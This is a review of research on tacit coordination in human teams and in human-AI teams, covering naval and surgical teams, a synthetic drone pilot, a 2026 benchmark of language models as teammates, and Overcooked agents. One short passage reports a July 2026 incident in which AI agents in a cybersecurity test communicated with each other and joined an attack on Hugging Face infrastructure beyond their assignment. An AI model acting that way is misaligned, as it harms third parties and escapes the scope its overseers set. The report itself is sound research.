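# What human-AI teams lose without the tacit coordination human teams rely on

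## How do human teams coordinate without talking about it?

In tacit coordination, people adjust to each other's actions and needs during shared work without discussing or planning it. For example, two movers on a staircase tilt a sofa at the same moment, or a cook takes a pan off the heat because a colleague is about to need the burner. Researchers have studied this since the 1980s, usually under the name implicit coordination, and mostly in teams that work fast and at some risk, such as naval command crews, pilots, surgeons and firefighters. Explicit coordination instead relies on spoken or written requests, plans, instructions and rules.

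Tacit coordination matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems now work in teams. An AI teammate is an AI system that holds a role in shared work and acts partly on its own initiative. Many current AI teammates run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text that can converse, write and, with the right tools, act as agents. A new human colleague provides a good deal of coordination without being asked. To measure how much of it an AI teammate provides, researchers have to start from what people do for each other and what difference it makes.

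### Anticipation and adjustment

*Team Implicit Coordination Processes* (2008), a theoretical article by Ramón Rico and three colleagues, gives a widely used definition of tacit coordination with two components. In anticipation, members form expectations about the task and about what the others will do and need. In dynamic adjustment, they keep changing their own behaviour to fit everyone else's.

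*Coordination Processes in Work Teams* (Rico, Sánchez-Manzanares and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a firefighter who is running a hose up a staircase and sees that the couplings could jam against the handrail. Without being asked or discussing it, the firefighter estimates how much hose the colleagues nearest the fire will need and joins the lengths at points where the couplings will not jam. The review lists four behaviours of this kind: giving teammates relevant information they have not requested, taking on part of a teammate's workload, monitoring the progress of the work and of teammates, and adapting to what others expect one to do.

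Rico and colleagues describe tacit coordination as happening without direct communication, yet the first behaviour on their list usually involves speaking. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty, who studied naval teams in the 1990s, instead called coordination explicit when information or resources move in response to a request, and tacit when somebody foresaw the need. By their definition, a team can talk constantly and still coordinate tacitly, as long as nobody has to ask. Most experimenters have followed Entin and Serfaty in practice, probably because an observer can count unrequested messages but not expectations. This difference in definitions may explain some of the disagreement in the field. Zimmermann (2022), in *Teamwork in Acute Care Teams*, undertook a systematic review partly because the findings on tacit coordination were not always consistent.

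### One operation, act by act

In an invented but ordinary case, a surgeon is removing part of a patient's bowel. An assistant surgeon stands opposite, a scrub nurse hands over the instruments, a circulating nurse fetches supplies, and an anaesthetist watches the patient's breathing and blood pressure. A junior doctor is in this operating theatre for the first time. Before the first cut, the team coordinated explicitly by confirming the patient's name and allergies aloud and going through the plan.

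Forty minutes into an operation, a blood vessel tears. The scrub nurse puts a clamp in the surgeon's palm before the surgeon says anything (anticipation). The assistant moves the suction tube to follow the surgeon's hands and lifts it clear as the clamp comes down (dynamic adjustment). The anaesthetist sees the suction bottle filling, starts extra fluid and mentions that the blood pressure is dropping (spoken anticipation). "It's coming from behind," the surgeon says. The anaesthetist answers "mm-hm", and the surgeon doesn't repeat it. The junior doctor notices that everyone has stopped chatting and saves a question for later. Then the surgeon asks for two units of blood (an explicit request). Once the bleeding is under control, the scrub nurse moves half a step so the junior doctor can see, and the assistant hands the junior doctor a retractor to hold.

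The tacit acts in this scene serve five functions. A teammate, human or machine, may or may not perform each one.

| Function | In the operation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Offering information and help unasked | The clamp arrives early; the anaesthetist reports the falling pressure | The surgeon has to stop and ask for each thing |
| Timing actions | The suction tube lifts as the clamp descends | Hands collide, or one person waits for the other |
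| Signalling understanding | "Mm-hm" | The surgeon repeats the remark, or wrongly assumes that the anaesthetist heard it |
| Inferring norms | The junior doctor works out that nobody asks questions during a bleed | Someone has to state the rule, or rebuke the person who broke it |
| Socializing newcomers | A better view, then a retractor to hold | The junior doctor remains a spectator |

A norm is an expectation about behaviour that a group shares and enforces, often without stating it. Socialization is the process by which a newcomer learns a group's norms, roles and relationships and becomes accepted as a member. Both work over weeks, whereas passing a clamp takes a second, and each has its own research tradition. The team experiments below are mostly about offering and timing.

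### What the team has to know

The scrub nurse could not have picked the clamp without knowing what surgeons do about a torn vessel. Researchers call this kind of knowledge a shared mental model. Team members have overlapping knowledge of the task, the equipment and each other's roles, which lets them predict what comes next. Rico and colleagues distinguish the stable part of this knowledge, such as who does what and which strategies are typical, from the team's picture of the present situation, which it updates as it works. The nurse needs both, because knowing how surgeons treat a torn vessel helps only once the nurse has noticed that the patient is bleeding.

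Teams also benefit from dividing knowledge among their members. The surgeon doesn't need to know where the hospital keeps a rarely used vascular graft, only that the circulating nurse knows. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed the idea of transactive memory in 1985, at first to describe how couples tend to rely on each other to remember certain things. In a team, a transactive memory system is the shared knowledge of who knows what, which lets each member rely on the others' expertise. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, on three dimensions. *Examining the Effects of Cognitive Assistive Agents on Team Coordination* (Begerowski, Waldherr and colleagues, 2022) summarizes these as specialization (members have different specialties), credibility (they can rely on one another's specialties) and coordination (they make use of the first two).

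Common ground is what the parties to an activity know, and know that they all know. Suppose the surgeon and the anaesthetist have each read in the notes that the patient takes a blood thinner. Both know it, but as long as neither knows that the other has read the notes, each has to mention it or risk that the other doesn't know. Grounding is the process of establishing common ground, and the anaesthetist's "mm-hm" is a small part of it. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) build on the work of the psychologist Herbert Clark. They argue that joint activity depends on people being able to predict each other, and that common ground makes them predictable.

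In the best-known experiment on transactive memory, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble a radio. Some trained with the people they would later work with, while others had the same training alone and met their group afterwards. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer errors. In a follow-up, a team-building exercise did not close the gap for groups whose members had trained separately, which suggests that the advantage did not come simply from members knowing and liking each other better. Moreland and Myaskovsky (2000) replaced the contact with a written ranking of everyone's skills at the parts of the task, and this alone improved both transactive memory and performance. So a good part of the benefit of joint training seems to come from knowing who is good at what, and some of that knowledge can be given in writing.

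DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined 231 correlations from 65 studies in a 2010 meta-analysis. Teams with better developed shared knowledge, including both mental models and transactive memory, worked together better, were more motivated and performed better. Shared knowledge still predicted performance after the researchers controlled for the teams' behaviour and motivation. These are correlations, and success may well build shared knowledge as much as result from it.

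The evidence that shared knowledge leads team members to help each other unasked is weaker than the theory suggests. Stout and colleagues (1999) measured both and found that better teams volunteered more information in advance when the workload was high, but found no significant link between this volunteering and the members' shared mental models. Waller and colleagues (2004) had a similar null result with nuclear power plant control crews, where the better crews put less effort into collecting information. Perhaps the measures of mental models were too crude. When a team stopped asking questions, many researchers took this as a sign of a shared mental model without testing for one.

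### Offering before anyone asks

In 1989, Kleinman and Serfaty had pairs of people allocate resources in a simulated task at three speeds. At low and moderate speed, the partners mostly asked each other for what they needed. At high speed, they talked less, made fewer requests, sent more resources without being asked, and performed as well as they had at the lower speeds. The experimenters called this shift implicit coordination.

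The usual measure of this is the anticipation ratio, the amount of information offered divided by the amount requested. Suppose that in the ten minutes before the vessel tears, team members offer 12 pieces of information unasked and make 12 requests, for a ratio of 12/12, or 1. In the ten minutes after, they offer 15 and request 3, for a ratio of 15/3, or 5. Total messages fall from 24 to 18 while the ratio rises from 1 to 5, the same pattern that Kleinman and Serfaty saw in their pairs.

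A second theatre team might offer 60 pieces of information and make 12 requests in the same ten minutes. Its ratio is also 5, but its members are sending four times as many messages and may be talking over each other, so it helps to look at the two counts separately as well. Definitions of the ratio also vary between papers, so figures from different studies are not always comparable. *Implicit Coordination Strategies for Effective Team Communication* (Butchibabu and three colleagues, 2016) describes it as total communications divided by requests. By that formula, the first team's ratio after the tear would be 18/3, or 6, and no team could score below 1.

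Entin and Serfaty's "Adaptive Team Coordination" (1999) is the standard reference for the claim that the ratio matters. They found higher ratios in better-performing teams and, under heavy workload, fewer errors where tacit coordination was more common. Their experiment appears to be one that the US Navy sponsored after disasters such as the one involving the USS Vincennes drew attention to how crews make decisions under stress. Two earlier accounts describe it. *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training* (Serfaty, 1996) reports that sixty military officers, in command teams of five, took part in a simulation of a warship's combat information centre. *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) covers the six teams at one of the two sites, where Green was a student and took part in the experiment.

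Each of Green's six teams played two combat scenarios, one low-stress and one high-stress. Two teams then received no real training. Two learned to recognize signs of stress and adapt to it as a team, including by watching for overloaded colleagues and helping them. The last two had the same training, and their leaders also gave a spoken summary of the situation every three minutes, so the others only had to speak up when something departed from it. These brief explicit reports served to make tacit coordination easier. All six teams then played two more scenarios while two observers rated them on scales from one to seven.

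The untrained teams scored about the same as before and the trained teams improved, at both levels of stress. After adjustment for the earlier scores, the effect of training was statistically significant (p = 0.011). However, there were only six teams, and the analysis seems to treat two observers' ratings of two scenarios per team as 24 independent ratings, so the p-value is probably too low. Serfaty, using data from both sites, also reports a significant improvement, especially under high stress, and more anticipation among team members. Green found no clear effect of stress on performance. That doesn't strictly contradict Serfaty, since training could help more under stress even if stress made little difference on average, but Green's data don't support a larger benefit under stress.

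Team members also have to choose what information to offer unprompted. Butchibabu and colleagues had 13 teams of four search nine virtual rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order. The players sat behind boards and communicated silently by choosing messages from a menu. Each could see only the blocks in the room they were in. The researchers divided unrequested messages into goal messages, about what a player would do next ("I'm going for the red block"), and status updates, about something that had just happened ("there's a red block in this room"). In the most complex task, the five fastest teams used more goal messages relative to status updates than the five slowest (p = .039). The comparison leaves out the teams in the middle and cannot show that the messages caused the speed. Still, the result makes sense in the operating theatre, where hearing "I'm about to release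 the clamp" instead of "the clamp is off" gives the anaesthetist time to get ready.

### Coordinating by movement alone

Message counts miss coordination that happens without messages. In *Measuring Implicit Spatial Coordination in Teams*, Nguyen, Woolley and Gonzalez (2025) studied teams whose members couldn't message each other and measured where they moved. They recruited 136 people online for a five-minute search-and-rescue game on a shared map, in 34 teams of two medics and two engineers. Players saw only the few squares around them, plus icons showing their teammates' roles and positions. Some victims lay under rubble that an engineer had to clear before a medic could help. Critically injured victims needed a medic and an engineer beside them at the same time, and could only be saved in the first three minutes. Each team played two rounds, and the researchers analysed the second.

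Out of three measures of movement, one predicted the score. It captures how well the two roles divide up the map:

specialization = E × (1 − O)

Here E is how similar the roles are in how widely they spread their movements, where 1 means identical, and O is their overlap, the number of squares both roles visited divided by the number either visited. If E is 0.9 and the roles overlap on 40 of 100 squares, specialization is 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54. If they overlap on only 20, it is 0.72. Specialization correlated with team score at r = .38. Teams with low specialization averaged 233 points, compared with 500 for the middle group and 506 for the highest, so dividing territory beyond a moderate level added almost nothing to the score.

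The other two measures, how differently the individual players explored and how much the distance between medics and engineers changed partway through, did not predict the score in the main analysis. The second result is a bit surprising, because the game seems to require that change. When the researchers followed teams over time, they found that the best teams kept medics and engineers close together while critical victims could still be saved and spread them out afterwards, while the worst teams failed to make the switch. But they chose which teams to plot by their scores, and the statistical support for an ideal amount of adjustment was marginal. They also report that "collective intelligence" accounts for nearly half of the link between specialization and score, but I would not rely on that finding.

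That figure deserves little weight because their index of collective intelligence includes the share of possible tasks that players completed, which is nearly the same as the score.

The study offers a way to observe tacit coordination directly. Team members couldn't ask each other for anything, so any coordination between medics and engineers had to come from the instructions, the map and watching each other's icons.

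### When it goes wrong between people

Tacit coordination depends on assumptions, and people can share a wrong one. Suppose the surgeon assumes the anaesthetist gave the antibiotic before the first cut, while the anaesthetist assumes the ward did. Each behaves as the other expects, so nobody asks, and the patient gets no antibiotic. Asking would have exposed the mistake at once, which is one reason surgical teams go through a checklist aloud even after years of working together. Rico and colleagues predict that long-standing teams will put less effort into reviewing their work afterwards, out of complacency or because old prejudices about one another have hardened.

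Novel situations cause a related problem. *Building team effectiveness through adaptation* (2019) points out that when the task changes, the team's mental model may no longer fit it, even though the members still share that model. Rico and colleagues cite studies of emergency crews, police and pilots in which tacit coordination worked well most of the time but not when something unexpected happened. Teams that then switched to talking things through did better than those that carried on in silence. This seems to conflict with the naval research, where good teams talk less under pressure. The difference is probably that a crew under pressure can rely on what it already knows if the work is familiar, whereas the members of a crew facing something new have to find out what the others are thinking.

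New members have none of this shared knowledge. Zimmermann cites a 1994 accident report according to which 44% of aviation accidents happened on a newly formed crew's first flight and 73% on its first day. Interpreting these figures requires knowing what share of all flights new crews make. If crews typically stayed together for three days of four flights each, one flight in twelve would be a first flight, and 44% would be alarming. If airlines changed crews after every second flight, half of all flights would be first flights, and 44% would mean they were slightly safer than average.

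One experiment, reported in *Team coordination dynamics*, suggests that familiarity can also hinder coordination. Team members returned for a second session, either with the same teammates or with different ones, and faced unexpected "roadblocks". The mixed teams coordinated more stably, and teams that were more stable tended to overcome more roadblocks. People who have just met new partners may cling less to a routine. Familiarity seems to help with work a team knows, but it may get in the way when the work changes. How an AI teammate compares with a human one may therefore depend on whether the human is a stranger or a colleague of ten years.

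### What counts as a loss

A hospital might try a robot in place of a scrub nurse and find that it offers the right instrument unasked 70 of the 100 times the surgeon needs one. The 30 misses are a weakness, but whether the team has lost anything depends on how a human nurse would have done with the same surgeon and the same operations. Compared with a nurse who would have got 95 right, the team has lost 25 well-timed instruments. It has gained five if the nurse is new to this surgeon and would have got only 65 right.

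Measuring the loss therefore requires comparing a human and an AI on the same task, either by having each fill the same role in turn or by assigning one or the other to comparable teams. If an AI does badly on a test that no human has taken, the result shows only a weakness. The weakness may be serious and worth fixing, but the test doesn't establish whether there is a loss or how large it is.

Even in a proper comparison, people may treat a partner differently because they believe it is a machine. A design that tells them what they are working with can't separate the effect of that belief from the effect of what the machine does. A team may also get the same result with more effort. A surgeon with an unhelpful robot can ask for every clamp, and the patient may do just as well while the surgeon ends the day hoarse and tired. An experimenter who recorded only patient outcomes would then miss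 a large loss that counting requests would reveal. A robot that never drops anything might even improve the result while anticipating poorly, so a better score doesn't prove that the tacit functions are intact.

Researchers who study office and software work often use a different comparison, in which people do a task with an AI and then without one. This helps an employer judge whether the AI is worth having, but it doesn't show what a human colleague would have noticed, offered or passed on in the AI's place.

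## Do AI teammates offer information and help unasked?

In 2016, a research group in Arizona reported on an experiment in which a computer program took one of the three seats in a drone crew. The program is long obsolete, but the design suits this question well because a program, a novice and an expert each filled the same seat in otherwise similar teams. Comparing the teams can therefore measure how much is lost when a program replaces a person, beyond showing that the program has a weakness.

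### A program in the pilot's seat

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a simulated drone crew that had up to 40 minutes to photograph 11 or 12 ground targets. The navigator planned the route and knew the speed and altitude limits at each point. The pilot flew the drone. The photographer ran the camera and knew how high and fast the drone should fly for a good picture.

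For each target, the navigator had to tell the pilot what was coming, the pilot and photographer had to agree on altitude and speed, and the photographer had to tell the other two once there was a good picture. They did all this by text chat. At each step, a teammate could offer the information or wait to be asked. If the photographer got the picture and didn't mention it, the pilot had no reason to fly on.

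Thirty teams each flew five missions, ten with each kind of pilot. The program used ACT-R, a software model of human memory, perception and action, with about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. The novice was a student as new to the task as the other two team members. The expert was one of the experimenters, who followed a script for passing on information and asking for it at the right moments.

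| Average | Program as pilot | Novice as pilot | Expert as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Team's efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Questions about others' status, last mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |

Teams with the program had slightly higher mission scores than teams with a novice in its place, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = .178). But the program's teams were significantly less efficient at the targets, a measure that depends on how long the team needed to get a good picture, and they volunteered fewer updates about what they were doing. They did worse than the expert's teams on all three measures.

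Cooke and colleagues conclude that teams with the program "pulled" information (asked for it) more than they "pushed" it (offered it). Their counts don't really support this. These teams asked far fewer questions than the others, and they gave about 2.6 updates for each question they asked, compared with 1.8 in the novices' teams and 1.7 in the expert's. By this rough version of the anticipation ratio, the teams that communicated worst would rank highest. It is more defensible to say that the program's teams offered less and didn't develop. In the other teams, questions became rarer with practice, as one would expect if people were learning to anticipate each other. In the program's teams they stayed level, although at five or six per mission they had little room to fall.

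The low number of questions may also come from how participants had to communicate with the program. It could not handle ordinary chat, so the researchers gave them a template. Navigators had to send each waypoint's name, type, speed limit, altitude limit and radius in full sentences, in a single message. The program probably could not have processed a typing error such as "haere" for "H-area". Navigators who followed the template gave the pilot information before it asked, but they did so because the researchers had told them to, not because they recognized what the pilot needed.

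Before the experiment, the program had flown 120 test runs with simple software agents as partners and averaged 889 points, well above the human pilots. With people it averaged 608. Technical faults account for some of the gap. In four of the 50 missions the program stopped interacting with its teammates, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores. Still, a pilot that excels with predictable software partners can evidently do much worse with people.

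### Rigid teams

The experimenters also introduced surprises, such as a new target in the middle of a mission. The odds of handling one successfully were about four times as high for the expert's teams as for the novices' teams, and the program's teams did no better than the novices'.

*Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* offers an explanation based on how much each kind of team reorganized its communication, its use of the controls and the drone's movements when conditions changed. Teams with the program reorganized least overall. Novice teams changed how they handled the controls and the drone more than how they communicated, while the expert's teams changed all three. The research group's analyses of message timing also found the most regular patterns in teams with the program and the least regular in novice teams. The expert's teams were in between and performed best.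 In at least one team, the regularity came partly from stretches in which nobody wrote anything.

People's beliefs about their partner may have contributed. In an earlier experiment in the same project, all the pilots were human, but the researchers told half the teams that the pilot was synthetic. The navigators and photographers in those teams gave the pilot more suggestions, reported less workload in the later missions and liked the pilot more. Cooke and colleagues found no significant difference in the flow of messages, but a later analysis by the same group found more regular timing in the teams that thought they had a synthetic pilot. Some of the rigidity may therefore come from how people treat a partner they believe is a machine.

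The expert's teams suggest that good teammates ask for information as well as offer it. *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) equates anticipation in this task with pushing information instead of pulling it. Yet the expert pilot's script consisted largely of well-timed questions, and these teams both asked and volunteered the most. Asking at the right moment also takes foresight, because the person asking has to know what the team will need next and who has it.

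### Sending parts before anyone asks

Begerowski and colleagues studied what a team gains when a machine does anticipate its teammates' needs. They had pairs of students at Clemson University build three carts from construction-toy tubes, connectors and panels. One student could handle only the blue parts and the other only the red, so they had to work together. A robot arm placed kits of parts on a conveyor.

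In one condition the robot only moved the kits, and the students had to keep track of what they needed. In the other, a more capable agent seemed to follow their progress through cameras, but an experimenter in another room was actually watching. As the students finished with one kit, the experimenter sent the next, and told them only once it was on its way.

The published results cover seven teams, four with the anticipating "agent" and three without. The four teams with it were faster on average, made fewer errors and gave slightly higher ratings to statements such as "my team proactively helped individual members". The researchers present these as early trends and report no statistical tests. Tests would not have helped much, because a pilot study this small could have produced only modest evidence at best. Seven teams can be divided into a group of four and a group of three in 35 ways,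 so even if anticipation did nothing, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that all four teams with the agent would beat all three without it.

It also can't show that an AI is able to anticipate, because a person did the anticipating. The case was easy too, because the students built the same cart three times from three kinds of kit, so the experimenter mostly had to judge when to send the next kit. A scrub nurse also has to judge which instrument the surgeon will want.

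### Testing current models as teammates

Far more evidence exists on what current language models do. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 240 tasks, 30 for each of eight aspects of teamwork. Three concern offering information and help: sharing and seeking information, taking initiative, and emotional intelligence. The other five are refusing dangerous shortcuts, speaking up about misconduct, steering distracted colleagues back to the main goal, negotiating with a pushy teammate, and taking over work that a weaker model began.

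The researchers run every task in three versions. In the first, the model works alone with all the facts. The second, which they call the baseline, usually puts the model in a team of two to five where everyone behaves well. In the third, the actual test, one teammate causes a problem, for example by keeping an important fact to itself without realizing that it matters. A model's score counts only the tasks it can solve alone, so a model that can't schedule an operation doesn't lose marks for failing to help a colleague schedule one. Suppose a model solves 27 of the 30 initiative tasks alone. The researchers count only its test runs on those 27, three per task, or 81 in all. If it passes 54, it scores 67%.

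The teammate who causes the problem follows a script of fixed lines. Other language models classify each message from the model under test, for instance as a specific question or a vague offer of help, and the classification determines the teammate's next line. The method resembles psychology experiments in which an actor behaves the same way towards every participant. The remaining teammates are smaller language models that write their own messages and hold private facts. Code checks the final result, such as whether the right patient is first on the list.

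Every model did worse once a teammate caused a problem. Averaged over all eight aspects, scores fell from the baseline to the test by between 20.2 points (Google's Gemini 4 Argon) and 46.6 points (DeepSeek V4 Pro). On tasks they could solve alone, the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost only about 3 points in a well-behaved team, but another 25 when a teammate caused a problem (leaving out the tasks about taking over work, which have a different baseline). These averages include negotiation, where nearly all models did badly, so they don't measure unasked help in particular.

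Wu and colleagues compare five "frontier" models from those three companies with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. These are the averages on the three relevant aspects at the models' default settings, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets.

| Share of tests passed | Frontier models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing and seeking information | 88% (74–94) | 30% (9–52) |
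| Taking initiative | 73% (54–87) | 16% (0–52) |
| Emotional intelligence | 45% (37–56) | 9% (2–17) |

Frontier models show much more initiative when they have more time to reason. At high effort, the pass rate rose from 73% to 98% for Gemini 4 Argon, from 80% to 98% for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 87% to 97% for GPT-6 Astra and from 72% to 90% for Claude Opus 5.5. A company willing to pay three to five times as much per task can already get a model that passes nearly all of these tests. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, fell from 52% to 27%. It wrote more but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89, so it read less of the shared files that revealed the unmet needs.

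### A latex allergy on somebody else's list

In one of the initiative tasks, the model plays a day-surgery nurse who schedules operating theatre 1 and has to finish tomorrow's list by five o'clock. The coordinator of theatre 2 announces that her list is done, but she has put a patient with a latex allergy fourth. Under the unit's rules he must go first, so that staff can prepare the room without latex overnight. The allergy appears only in his medical record.

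Nobody asks the model to check the other list. To pass, it has to open that list and the records of the five patients on it, connect the allergy with the rule, and tell the coordinator. She is scripted to hand over the list only if the model names the problem or proposes a specific change. If it only offers general help, she replies that everything is fine, as busy colleagues tend to. Once she hands over the list, the model has to move the patient with the allergy to first place and adjust the other times.

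Claude Opus 5.5 finished its own list, opened hers, and found that the patient had once had a severe allergic reaction. It warned her and said it hadn't changed her list. When she told it to go ahead, it moved him to first place, at half past eight, and asked her to check the result because she still had to sign it off. GPT-6 Astra reread the scheduling rules eight times and its own patients' records four times, but never opened the other list. It correctly reported that no patient in theatre 1 had a documented latex allergy, but it missed the man at risk in theatre 2.

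Opus is not always the more considerate colleague. In another task, the model works in a university's purchasing office when a supplier announces a 9% price rise from Monday. A colleague on leave has an approved £18,640 order with that supplier, due to go out that day. This time Astra checked the team's queue, found the order and placed it early, saving £1,677.60. Opus read the announcement four times but protected only its own orders. Both models could do both tasks alone.

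In a closer study of six models, Wu and colleagues found that in 88 of 91 failed runs, the model never noticed that anyone needed anything. Models acted in 73 of the 76 runs in which they did notice a need. The researchers judge noticing mainly by what a model writes to its teammates, so a model that saw a need and kept quiet would count as not having noticed. But in the cases they describe in detail, records of which files the model opened support the simpler explanation that it never looked.

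Models also overlooked more when they were busy. Three of the six models took the initiative in 92% of runs on a quiet day, but in 72% when they had more work of their own and routine messages kept arriving. By contrast, the pairs in Kleinman and Serfaty's 1989 experiment sent each other more without being asked as the pace increased. The comparison is loose, because those pairs were working on a single task and knew what their partner was likely to need, while the models had to discover the need in a file they had no particular reason to open. The models' situation is closer to ordinary office life, where busy people also overlook things.

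More help is not always better. Wu and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate with each other and joined an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment. According to the evaluation organization METR, they joined partly out of "a general inclination to help their 'peers'".

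### Getting information out of other people

The frontier models' 88% on sharing and seeking information mostly reflects whether a model asks for information, not whether it offers it. In one task, a jet with engine trouble has to land at one of three sites, and each of the four team members knows something the others don't. The ground liaison recommends the site called Bravo, but has a report that Bravo's runway is flooded and will share it only if somebody asks about Bravo.

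Kimi K3.1 Pro volunteered its own information, a warning of dangerous crosswinds at another site, and then agreed to Bravo. It failed all six runs. Gemini 4 Argon asked the liaison whether the notes had anything about Bravo or the third site, and passed all six. By Entin and Serfaty's definition, Kimi's unrequested contribution was tacit coordination and Gemini's question was explicit coordination. Frontier models' high scores here show that they are good at asking, which matters a great deal for the passengers, but are little evidence of whether they volunteer what they know.

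The emotional-intelligence tasks add a person who is reluctant to talk. In one, four colleagues are choosing a restaurant, and one has a severe shellfish allergy. The colleague who usually makes the booking knows that shellfish contaminated the kitchen at restaurant B the night before. He wrongly refers to a nut allergy, a teammate corrects him in front of everyone, and he goes quiet. Claude Opus 5.5 asked him whether his notes mentioned any problem at restaurant B, including shellfish. He asked to move on, and the team booked restaurant B. To pass, Opus needed to go back to his mistake and make him feel safe speaking again.

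This result depends heavily on the script. It is hard to believe that many people would keep quiet about a danger to a colleague's life when asked directly, just because of a small embarrassment. In a more realistic task, a ship's officer is reluctant to wake the captain about a hurricane because the captain told him off the last time. Opus offered to make the call with him and take responsibility, and he then shared his figures. An older model, Qwen 3.7 Max, kept explaining why he ought to call and never got the figures. The officer's reluctance is easy to understand, and a good senior officer might respond as Opus did. But the tasks measure whether a model finds the response that the task designers consider right, and nobody has checked whether real people would open up in the same circumstances.

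The 45% score for emotional intelligence is also less certain than the initiative scores. The two language models that did most of the classifying agreed on 68% of the messages in the emotional intelligence tasks, compared with 96% in the initiative tasks.

### Compared with whom?

No one has compared any of these scores with a person's. A frontier model at its default setting misses about a quarter of the chances to take the initiative, but a nurse in a hurry might miss half of them or hardly any. People have well-known weaknesses in these situations. Wu and colleagues based many of the information tasks on research going back to 1985, which found that groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows and overlook what only one member knows. They based the initiative tasks partly on research showing that bystanders are less likely to help when others could. The benchmark thus shows that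 current models have weaknesses, but not that a team would lose anything by using one in place of a person.

The models also have no history with their teammates. A nurse who had worked with the theatre 2 coordinator for years might know that she writes her lists in between caring for patients, and so check them. A test of three to eight rounds of conversation can hardly measure what people learn about each other over time.

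The drone experiment has the opposite limitation. It measured a loss against human pilots, but the program it tested needed a template to understand its teammates. Current models have no trouble with typing errors or informal chat, so there is no reason to expect the same loss today. However, models of similar general ability can still differ as teammates. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 are within a point of each other on an index of general ability, but Gemini scored 11 points higher as a teammate. General ability explains 85% of the variance in overall scores, so more capable models will probably be better teammates on average. A buyer choosing between two models of similar ability would need to test them in a team.

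The benchmark's live partners are all language models, which answer promptly and at length, whereas people may ignore a message or resent the suggestion that their list contains a mistake. An offer of help that works on a scripted coordinator could annoy a human one, particularly if it is repeated often.

### Knowing who knows what

People notice a colleague's need more easily when they know what each colleague does. In human teams, this knowledge forms the transactive memory system. An AI teammate may not know who is responsible for what, and, separately, the people may not know what to rely on the AI for. The purchasing task depends on whether the AI knows who is responsible for what. Astra could find the absent colleague's order because the office kept a queue showing who had ordered what and when. Opus failed because it didn't check the queue, which was a written substitute for what people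 in a small office might remember.

The Clemson pilot study provides weak evidence on the second question. Students whose "agent" sent kits unasked gave higher ratings than students in the other teams for specialization, the sense that different members have different expertise, but about the same ratings for credibility and coordination. Perhaps they came to see choosing the parts as the agent's job, though with seven teams this is little more than a guess.

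In *Who/What is My Teammate?*, McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021) found a much larger difference in how people saw their teams. People in mixed human-AI teams rated their team's shared understanding 58% lower than people in all-human teams did. The study recruited 60 people online to play a simulation in which a police, a fire and a hazardous-materials coordinator send vehicles to emergencies. Ten teams had three people, ten had two people and an AI, ten had one person and two AIs, and ten had only AIs. Only the people could use a chat window. The mixed teams nonetheless scored higher than the all-human teams, and the AI-only teams scored highest.

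The game rewarded sending the right vehicle quickly, so an AI could raise the score without telling anyone anything. A manager who looked only at the score would see an improvement and miss that the people no longer felt they understood what their team was doing. The study measured that feeling, not what they actually knew, and it can't separate the effect of silent partners from the effect of artificial ones. A third condition, with human partners who were not allowed to chat, would have helped.

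In *Leading Teams in the Digital Age* (Larson, 2021), 63 teams did a set of problem-solving and creativity tasks on their own, then twice more with Vero, a newcomer that seemed to be an AI able to communicate. A hidden person operated Vero using prepared messages. In some teams Vero contributed to the task, in others it only supported how the team worked together, and in the rest it did both. People's expectations of an AI teammate influenced how the team developed its knowledge of who knew what, and the quality of that knowledge was related to how the team communicated.

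Teams responded least well when Vero supported their teamwork but did none of the task itself. They did not object to this support when Vero also contributed to the task. An AI that reminds people to share what they know may therefore be more welcome if it also has information to share. Larson's results don't show whether people hold an AI to a stricter standard than a person, because none of the teams got a human newcomer. A new colleague who joined only to comment on the others' teamwork might also have been unwelcome.

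## Can an AI partner fit its actions to a person's without words?

Tacit coordination involves dynamic adjustment as well as anticipation, as when the assistant surgeon lifts the suction tube out of the clamp's way. Researchers have mostly used cooperative video games to study whether machines can adjust like this, because a program can control one player's character and the computer records every step.

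Researchers' favourite test is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced for this purpose. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, tip it onto a plate and carry it to the serving counter, which earns both of them 20 points. The cooks can move, stand still or use whatever is in front of them, but they can't send each other messages.

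### Clockwise or anticlockwise

In a kitchen named Coordination Ring, the cooks have to travel between opposite corners along a narrow corridor that runs around a central counter. Clockwise and anticlockwise work equally well as long as both cooks choose the same direction. If they choose different directions, they meet head-on and neither can pass.

The philosopher David Lewis called a stable solution to a coordination problem a convention. Driving on the left, for example, works because everyone else does it, and driving on the right would work just as well. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) applies the term to what AI agents learn in cooperative games.

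An agent trained by self-play practises with copies of itself. Suppose that early in training it happens to go clockwise around the kitchen slightly more often. Its copies have the same tendency, so clockwise trips end in fewer collisions and more soup, and training strengthens the habit until the agent hardly ever goes the other way. A second training run, started from different random numbers, may produce an agent that goes anticlockwise. Each agent does very well with its own copies, but the two collide when they share a kitchen.

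Most games require many arbitrary choices of this kind. Two separately trained agents will agree on a single either-or choice half the time, but they will agree on all of ten independent choices in only one pairing out of 1,024 (2¹⁰).

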